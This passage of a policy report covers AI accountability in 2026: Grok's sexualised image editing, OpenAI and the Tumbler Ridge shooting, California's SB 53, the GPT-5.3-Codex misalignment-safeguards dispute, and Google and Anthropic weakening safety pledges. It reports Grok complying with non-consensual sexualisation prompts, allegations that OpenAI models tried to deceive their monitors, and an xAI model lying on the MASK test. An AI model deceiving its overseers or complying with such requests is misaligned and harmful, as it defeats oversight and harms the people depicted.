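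This gave them the same kind of leverage that California and Delaware had over OpenAI's restructuring. Character.AI wanted to sell by early December and needed a judge's approval. But at the first hearing nobody had offered to buy the chatbot business, and Disney's $20 million offer was for a technology licence and did not include users' conversations. If the states' conditions put off every buyer, the chatbots might shut down, and the chat histories would be one of the few things left to sell. The company's privacy policy allows it to disclose the histories in a sale.

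### Grok's sexualised images

Just before Christmas 2025, xAI added a button to Elon Musk's social network, X, that let users edit any picture there with its chatbot Grok. People used it to undress women and children in photographs. Social Media Today cited an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that X users were at one stage generating 190 sexualised images a minute. Over 11 days, more than 23,000 of the images depicted children.

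Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reported on 2 January that xAI had said nothing for days. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reported that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 9 January X limited image editing to paying users, who could still use it to undress people in images. Malaysia and Indonesia then blocked access, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation. On 14 January xAI announced limits on image editing for all users.

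Pressure almost certainly caused this concession. The company had been silent while the story was only in the press. It first acted on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and it acted again after two countries had cut off access.

The new limits worked mainly where the public could see them. Grok's account on X produced far fewer sexualised images, but the chatbot itself still complied with most requests when nine Reuters reporters tested it. They uploaded photographs of themselves in ordinary clothes and asked Grok to sexualise them, often adding that the person had not consented or would feel humiliated. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round, which dev.ua dates to 14 to 16 January, and 29 of 43 in the second. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance because there were so few prompts. Malwarebytes noted that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts,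 so xAI could have built a safeguard that worked.

In June WIRED looked through hundreds of public links to Grok-generated content and found dozens of sexualised images and videos, some of real people who had not consented. xAI removed the ones WIRED found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Regulators moved much more slowly than the news coverage. By mid-October Ofcom, which can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, had made no findings. It had got X to fix an age check that sometimes let unverified accounts see pornography, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) says this fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom also decided that it could not investigate images that Grok creates as a standalone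 tool, because the UK's Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot.

The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had filed. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

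Legislators produced the more lasting result, a ban that applies to every company whether or not xAI keeps its own promise. EU governments and the European Parliament were already revising the AI Act, and after the Grok scandal they used the revision to ban systems that create non-consensual sexual images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

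### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended reporting her to the police and its leaders declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

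Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes if OpenAI did not do so "very quickly", and The Logic reported that ministers had two planned bills in mind. OpenAI's vice president of global policy sent the government a list of commitments two days after the meeting and 16 days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026).

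OpenAI's old test for calling the police was whether a user posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that reviewers now applied this test more flexibly, because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, the means and the timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. But she wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria "several months ago", and Global News got no answer when it asked exactly when the changes took effect. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI did not make the most important change in the letter in response to the ministers.

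OpenAI's new promises were a direct contact for Canadian police, referrals to local helplines, and better detection of banned users who return, as the shooter had done with a second account. In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, also asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

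Reporting more users to police also has drawbacks, and Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued that companies should be more open about their practices instead. To use invented figures, if a chatbot had 500 million users and its reviewers wrongly judged one in 100,000 of them dangerous, police would get 5,000 reports about harmless people. To check the new policy, outsiders would need to know how many people OpenAI reports, how many of them police consider a threat, and how many dangerous users it misses.

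OpenAI has been less forthcoming about its original decision. Altman apologised for not alerting the police, and the company gave them the shooter's chat logs after the attack, but it refused to show the logs to the province. British Columbia sued in California on 21 September, seeking the cost of a new school and changes to ChatGPT, among other things. In October OpenAI challenged in court an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI faces 37 other US lawsuits over the shooting, so producing those documents could cost it far more than setting up a new telephone line to the police.

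### What companies conceded

| Case | Concession | Days from publicity | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | No open-ended chats for under-18s | About 370 | Common Sense Media had found earlier measures inadequate |
| OpenAI and teenagers | Parental controls | 34 | A year later, alerts failed on newly linked accounts; OpenAI disputes the method |
| Grok | Limits on image editing for all users | 12 | Chatbot still complied with 45 of 55 Reuters prompts, then 29 of 43 |
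| Tumbler Ridge | Police contact and better detection of returning users | At most 16, counting from the shooting | Would require figures on police reports and missed threats |

All of these are changes to a product or to how a company handles its users. They don't give outsiders a say in whether a model is ready for release or slow the development of the next one, so the decisions behind the harm may stay the same. A new image filter, for example, does not add staff to Grok's safety team. Vergnolle notes that internal documents suggest the team had two or three people for most of 2025.

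Part of the reason is legal. A family has to connect its loss to something the company did, which is much easier with a missing age check or an unsent alert than with a weak board. Judges are also more comfortable ordering a company to fix a product than to reorganise itself. The clearest possible exception is the September 2025 letter from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring and could ask for governance changes that a family would have struggled to win in court.

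### Whether visible harms crowd out catastrophic ones

Campaigners who worry about catastrophic risks have some reason to welcome these cases. An office that investigates a death linked to a chatbot learns how to demand an AI company's records and read its safety claims. California's attorney general opened an investigation into Grok in January and later investigated the Hugging Face attack. He also joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models, according to the California Department of Justice. In its lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT users, Idaho also blames OpenAI for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

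The chatbot cases over child safety gave officials a lawsuit in which they could also raise catastrophic risk, but it took the Hugging Face attack, a security failure, to make them do so. Florida had already sued over harm to users but asked for limits on new models only after the attack. The eight states also sued after it.

Visible harms can also draw time and political attention away from other rules. The EU's revision of the AI Act banned sexual deepfakes but postponed duties on high-risk systems. Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, so legislators did not give up protection against catastrophic risk in exchange for the ban. But the revision shows how easily they can tighten one rule and loosen another in the same law.

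The eight states may face a similar choice if they negotiate with OpenAI. The company could offer reliable parental alerts, better age checks and a large payment without much effect on its research. The states' evidence about teenagers would help them get those terms, but it would give them little leverage on the demand OpenAI has most reason to resist, the one about self-improving models.

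## Laws that make a company's own safety policy binding

Harm to chatbot users gives officials little leverage over how a company develops its next model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does cover that work, but it holds each large developer to a safety framework that the developer wrote. A company that skips a pre-release test its framework calls for breaks the law, even though the law doesn't specify the test.

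### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The statute is reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

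| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part | At or before release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
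| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach them, the use of outside assessors, and the security of model weights. The statute does not specify how low the thresholds should be or how strong the safeguards should be.

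SB 53's duty to report on each model is firmer. A delay like Google's in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro would now violate the law for any model above the computing threshold. The law exempts models that a company shares mainly for development or evaluation, but Google could hardly have claimed this exemption for an "experimental" model that it opened to the public.

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Most of the harm alleged in the chatbot lawsuits therefore falls outside the statute.

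Employees get some protection if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation. The protection covers only staff whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over them or the problem. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

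The Right to Warn signatories had asked for an anonymous channel and the freedom to warn the public, but SB 53 does not protect public warnings. It also does not protect reports to outside evaluators, so Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR, over which he says OpenAI fired him, would not by themselves be protected.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only against large developers. Each penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. A delay that lost a developer $1 billion in sales would cost it as much as 1,000 maximum penalties, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent.

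### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. Misalignment means behaviour that the developer does not intend, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

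The disagreement is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the last column, OpenAI must "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. In the previous column, which explains the risk, OpenAI wrote that such a model could get around its controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

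The Midas Project read the safeguards column as written, so the High rating alone was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI read the two columns together and concluded that it needed the safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy. In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it would clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

The wording favours the Midas Project because the instruction is unconditional. OpenAI's reading has some logic, though, since the combined risk is the only reason given in the table for these safeguards. Another passage in the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is rated High in any tracked category. This also seems to support the Midas Project, but it appears under the heading of long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could say that the passage applies only to models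 with that ability.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI's safety report also includes a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that the model made progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. This does not prove that the model could run a whole attack alone, but it makes that harder to rule out with confidence.

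OpenAI came close to conceding that it could not have met the stricter standard. It monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The case therefore depends almost entirely on whether the framework required the safeguards. It also concerns OpenAI's internal use of the model more than the public release that drew attention to the case.

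An honest misreading might not excuse OpenAI. SB 53 exempts false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exemption for failing to follow a framework. Good faith could still reduce the penalty. A judge would have to decide how to read an unclear promise. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and doing the same with safety policies would give companies a reason to write clearly. If judges instead deferred to each company's account of what it had meant, companies could use vague wording as a defence.

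The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Bonta does not appear to have brought any action under SB 53 as of early December 2026.

### Why California sued under older laws

The first page of the California Department of Justice's November complaint cites the unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, but not SB 53. The case could still involve SB 53, because a breach of it could count as an unlawful practice under unfair-competition law. When the department announced its subpoena in October, it named two new laws on children's chatbots and toys that it was ready to enforce, but did not name SB 53.

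The older statutes offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models and, the Associated Press reported, to make it give up profits from practices he calls risky. Each unfair-competition penalty is smaller than an SB 53 fine, but a court might impose one for each misled customer, while it could hardly count a single missing safeguard as many violations.

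The Hugging Face attack also fits awkwardly into SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Most of the definition's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none is known to have occurred. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive their monitors, but he would also have to prove that the other conditions were met.

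If the attack qualified, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. Outsiders cannot check whether it reported the attack, because these reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, which may show how many incidents companies reported but not which companies they involved.

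A claim that OpenAI broke its framework might be simpler. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Not for Private Gain looked for a published update and found none, and soon afterward OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had classed as critical. OpenAI may have specified those safeguards internally, or changed the policy and used the 30 days that SB 53 allows for publishing a change. Bonta, unlike a watchdog group, can demand the records that would settle this.

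Private plaintiffs might have a narrow way to enforce SB 53 through California's unfair-competition law. California courts have let people use that law to enforce statutes that give them no right to sue, and SB 53 reserves only the civil penalty for the attorney general. Someone who had lost money or property because of a breach of SB 53 could therefore ask for an injunction. OpenAI would presumably reply that legislators wanted one public official to make enforcement decisions, and no court has ruled on the point.

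### How the companies and their critics shaped the text

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, based SB 53 on their report. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

Three advocacy groups, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, brought the proposal for the new bill to its author, according to a California Legislature analysis. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, later joined the criticism of GPT-5.3-Codex and told his followers that OpenAI's framework did not look ambiguous to him. His knowledge of the law is useful, but he also has an interest in seeing the state enforce it.

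The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show how the bill changed on its way through the legislature.

| Subject | Earlier version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Describes testing procedures "in specific detail" | Describes how the company approaches ten subjects |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general | None |
| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
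| Incident reports | To the attorney general | To the Office of Emergency Services |
| Risks from internal use | No regular report in the summary | Regular confidential summaries to the state |

The most important loss was the audit, which would have checked whether each company had substantially complied with its own policy, the central question in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. But the final amendments also strengthened the bill by adding the reports on internal use and extending several duties to smaller frontier developers.

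The summaries record what legislators changed but not who persuaded them. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, by Shen and Lim, reports that companies were divided and that Anthropic supported the bill early, although it preferred a federal standard. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law makes a much smaller concession, which allows state officials to let companies meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

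Industry's influence is easier to see in New York. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After lobbying by technology companies, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban, brought the text close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. In New York, it gave opponents of a stricter bill a ready alternative.

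### When the company writes the rule

A company that faces penalties for breaking its policy has a reason to promise less. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critique published by The Midas Project, Gallagher argues that Anthropic did this just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the statute and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. According to Gallagher, the framework sets out levels of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could then rewrite the voluntary policy, as it did in February 2026, without changing the framework that the state can enforce.

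Gallagher's group campaigns in these disputes, but SB 53 does permit this arrangement. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, but does not forbid them from making bigger promises elsewhere.

The way companies measure danger also leaves gaps. OpenAI's 2025 framework focuses on "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI said its wider safety work also covered smaller harms, but its formal thresholds were designed for disasters far larger than the law's minimum. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misalignment but concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its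 safeguards work.

Precise promises are easier to enforce. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but if a similar release happened now, the attorney general could cite a specific number in court.

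Google's rule is less exact. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told The Midas Project that its existing evaluations covered the update, then said it had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety document. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model, which Google has not confirmed. If so, users had a new frontier model for seven days before Google published the report that SB 53 requires at release.

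Defenders of SB 53 have a good reply to some of these criticisms. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. A test written into law in 2025 might have been useless a year later, but companies would still have had to run it. Politics also limited what legislators could pass, since the stricter bill had been vetoed. And unlike voluntary frameworks, SB 53 requires a company that weakens its framework to explain the change publicly, and a company that secretly ignores its framework risks a lawsuit if an employee reports the breach.

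However, no official has to approve a change to a company's safety policy or accept the company's explanation for it, and SB 53 does not clearly require the company to publish the change before acting on it. A company could arguably relax a safeguard, release the model and publish its reasons four weeks later. Requiring notice before a weaker rule takes effect would give officials and critics time to object without making legislators write technical standards.

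### Audits and stronger regulators

Other governments have started to fill these gaps. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. A permanent office can learn how companies write their frameworks and notice when they change them, while California's attorney general has to do this alongside his other work.

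Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires third-party safety audits starting in 2028. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first such law in the nation. If GPT-5.3-Codex had been subject to such an audit, an outside auditor could have examined the disputed safeguards and OpenAI's internal tests of autonomy without waiting for a leak. California passed its own laws on AI auditors in 2026, a year after legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53.

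The value of an audit depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and who reads the findings. Anthropic's business ties with Accenture show why independence needs a definition. Even a good auditor can't make up for a weak framework, since, as Gallagher points out, a company with an undemanding policy would probably pass. Gallagher suggests a system like financial accounting, in which an expert body writes the standards and a government regulator oversees it. That would answer Ball's worry about legislators writing technical rules, but the experts would need to be independent of the few companies that employ most of the people with relevant knowledge.

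The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies say. Most large developers have signed a code of practice that sets out how to do this, including which risks their safety frameworks must cover. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $30 billion in revenue could be fined up to $900 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

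These powers give the Commission far more leverage than any state official has, provided it is willing to use them against American companies. Its slow investigation of Grok under a different law gives reason to doubt that it is. Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The legislators behind the three state laws thought more was needed. On 4 September 2026, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of AI development that outsiders would verify. They said the pact would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. The pact would be another voluntary commitment unless a legislature later adopted it.

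## How companies withdraw or weaken their promises

SB 53 lets a company weaken its safety framework as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. Most safety commitments have even less legal protection. Google ended its promise not to build AI for weapons by editing a web page, and Anthropic ended its promise to pause dangerous development by publishing a new version of its policy.

### Five ways to end a commitment

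A reversal is easiest to notice when a company openly repeals a promise. A company can also reword the promise, narrow what it covers, excuse itself if a rival behaves badly, or leave the text unchanged and fail to keep the promise.

| Form | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open repeal | Google's AI principles, February 2025 | No technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |
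| Rewording | Anthropic's rule on models that can spread and survive on their own, October 2024 | A "threshold" that triggered stricter safeguards | A "checkpoint" that triggers more tests |
| Escape clause | OpenAI's safety framework, April 2025 | No exception for rivals' conduct | OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Narrower scope | Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Among insiders, left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Leaves out all "sophisticated insiders" too |
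| Quiet non-performance | OpenAI's alignment research, 2023 to 2024 | 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 | No change to the text, but the team reportedly never got it |

Both Anthropic examples appear in the changelog of the company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it to a new model. It explained that the standard was meant to keep novices from getting help with biological weapons, and that they were more likely to get that help through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. This is plausible, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, has since written that stopping skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model would have been unrealistic in the time available.

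The changelog also records that in March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define its tests for the next level of danger by the time it had built models at the current level. Changelogs are public, but few people read them. A post that May criticized the company under the title *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

To use its escape clause, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, if several companies adopted the same clause, one careless developer could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards to a level just above its own.

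In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a new team that would study how to control AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the promised share. Both of the team's leaders had just resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Outsiders could not have noticed the shortfall, because AI companies do not publish how they divide their chips among teams.

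### Google's promise not to build weapons

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of Google employees signed a petition against it in April 2018 and dozens resigned the following month. Google said it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons.

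Google called the principles "concrete standards", but also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". It gave up less than the headlines suggested, since it would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. The pledge may not have covered Maven, because injuring people is not obviously the "principal purpose" of software that analyses video. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

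On 4 February 2025, Google removed from its website its entire list of AI applications it would not pursue. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, compared the page with earlier screenshots. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), the new text promises oversight and due diligence but rules out no type of product. It still mentions international law and human rights, but Google now says its oversight should align with them, where in 2018 it refused to build technology that contravened them.

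Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that accompanied the change, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. That is a reason to help democratic governments, which the old principles already allowed in many areas, but it does not explain why Google needed to be free to build weapons.

#### What had changed since 2018

Thomas Kurian took over Google's cloud business in 2019 and pursued government contracts. Google's founders gave up their executive posts the same year. But Pichai had announced the pledge and was still chief executive when Google removed it, so new leadership is at most part of the explanation.

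Google's 2018 pledge against using AI for weapons and surveillance set it apart from Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*, but the market then changed. In December 2022, Google joined both companies and Oracle in a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios in 2026 that companies' once broad refusal of military work had changed markedly.

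Google's employees were also in a weaker position. The company cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Engineers who objected to military work could still threaten to resign, but the threat was less effective once Google's main rivals were doing the same work.

The protest that followed was much smaller than in 2018. The privacy group EPIC objected the next day, in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), that Google had replaced its commitments with vague language. In April the Financial Times reported that about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London were seeking to join a union, partly because of the dropped pledge. Google did not restore the pledge. The 2018 protesters could demand that Google let a particular contract lapse, while those in 2025 were objecting to a deleted paragraph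 and had no single deal to stop.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a stated level of danger, the policy required Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards or stop. Anthropic called the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable (quoted in Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI).

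Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It promises a delay only for a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Even then, the promise depends on what competitors are doing.

| When Anthropic has a highly capable model | Does it promise to delay if its safeguards are inadequate? |
|---|---|
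| No competitor will soon have one | Yes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Every competitor that has one, or soon will, has strong safeguards | Yes, until Anthropic at least matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No |

The bottom row may well describe the usual state of the industry. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

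Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund found that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead.

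#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

Anthropic (2026) also said that its danger thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low. But a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. Pausing on such uncertain evidence might not persuade governments or rivals to act.

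Anthropic also doubted it could build the safeguards its old policy implied later models would need. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which says protecting a model from the most capable national intelligence agencies is "currently not possible".

Karnofsky gave a more uncomfortable reason. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. Removing the penalty reduces this pressure, but Anthropic could also have let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

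#### What the critics said

Williams and Freund worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but a report that admits high risk and justifies the release anyway probably will not. They also thought other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

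Other critics felt misled. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. Another commenter said people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone, but said that the policy had always allowed revisions and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

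The commenters have the stronger argument. An exception in a footnote does little to correct what staff tell people in conversation, and a company that benefits from a reputation for making binding commitments has a duty to say when that reputation is wrong. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz was also critical, but gave Anthropic credit for repealing the promise openly instead of silently breaking it later.

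#### What Anthropic offered in exchange

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It must now also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it.

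An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply.

The Roadmap's goals are not binding, and some were easy. On 2 April, 37 days after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had met two goals, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report. Launching a project is much easier than finishing it, although Anthropic did replace the research goal with more detailed ones.

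Anthropic has revised the new policy four times since February, strengthening it in some ways and weakening it in others. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. The trust helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. In July Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must be shown the complete Risk Reports. In version 3.0, it promised them to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version left out too much. In version 3.4, it promises them to at least 200 people, and a version with minimal redactions to the rest.

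The July revision also changed the definition of a highly capable model. A model would not count if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic explains that the definition is meant to capture a runaway acceleration. But the promises to delay apply only to models that meet the definition, so narrowing it means the promises cover fewer cases.

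### Why companies go back on their word

Companies usually blame competition, and it probably is the main reason for the wider retreat, since four companies with different leaders and histories had weakened their pledges to pause by mid-2026. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard these policies "once they become inconvenient". Hermle and Leicht reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not pay for billion-dollar training runs at a company that let safety commitments reduce its returns.

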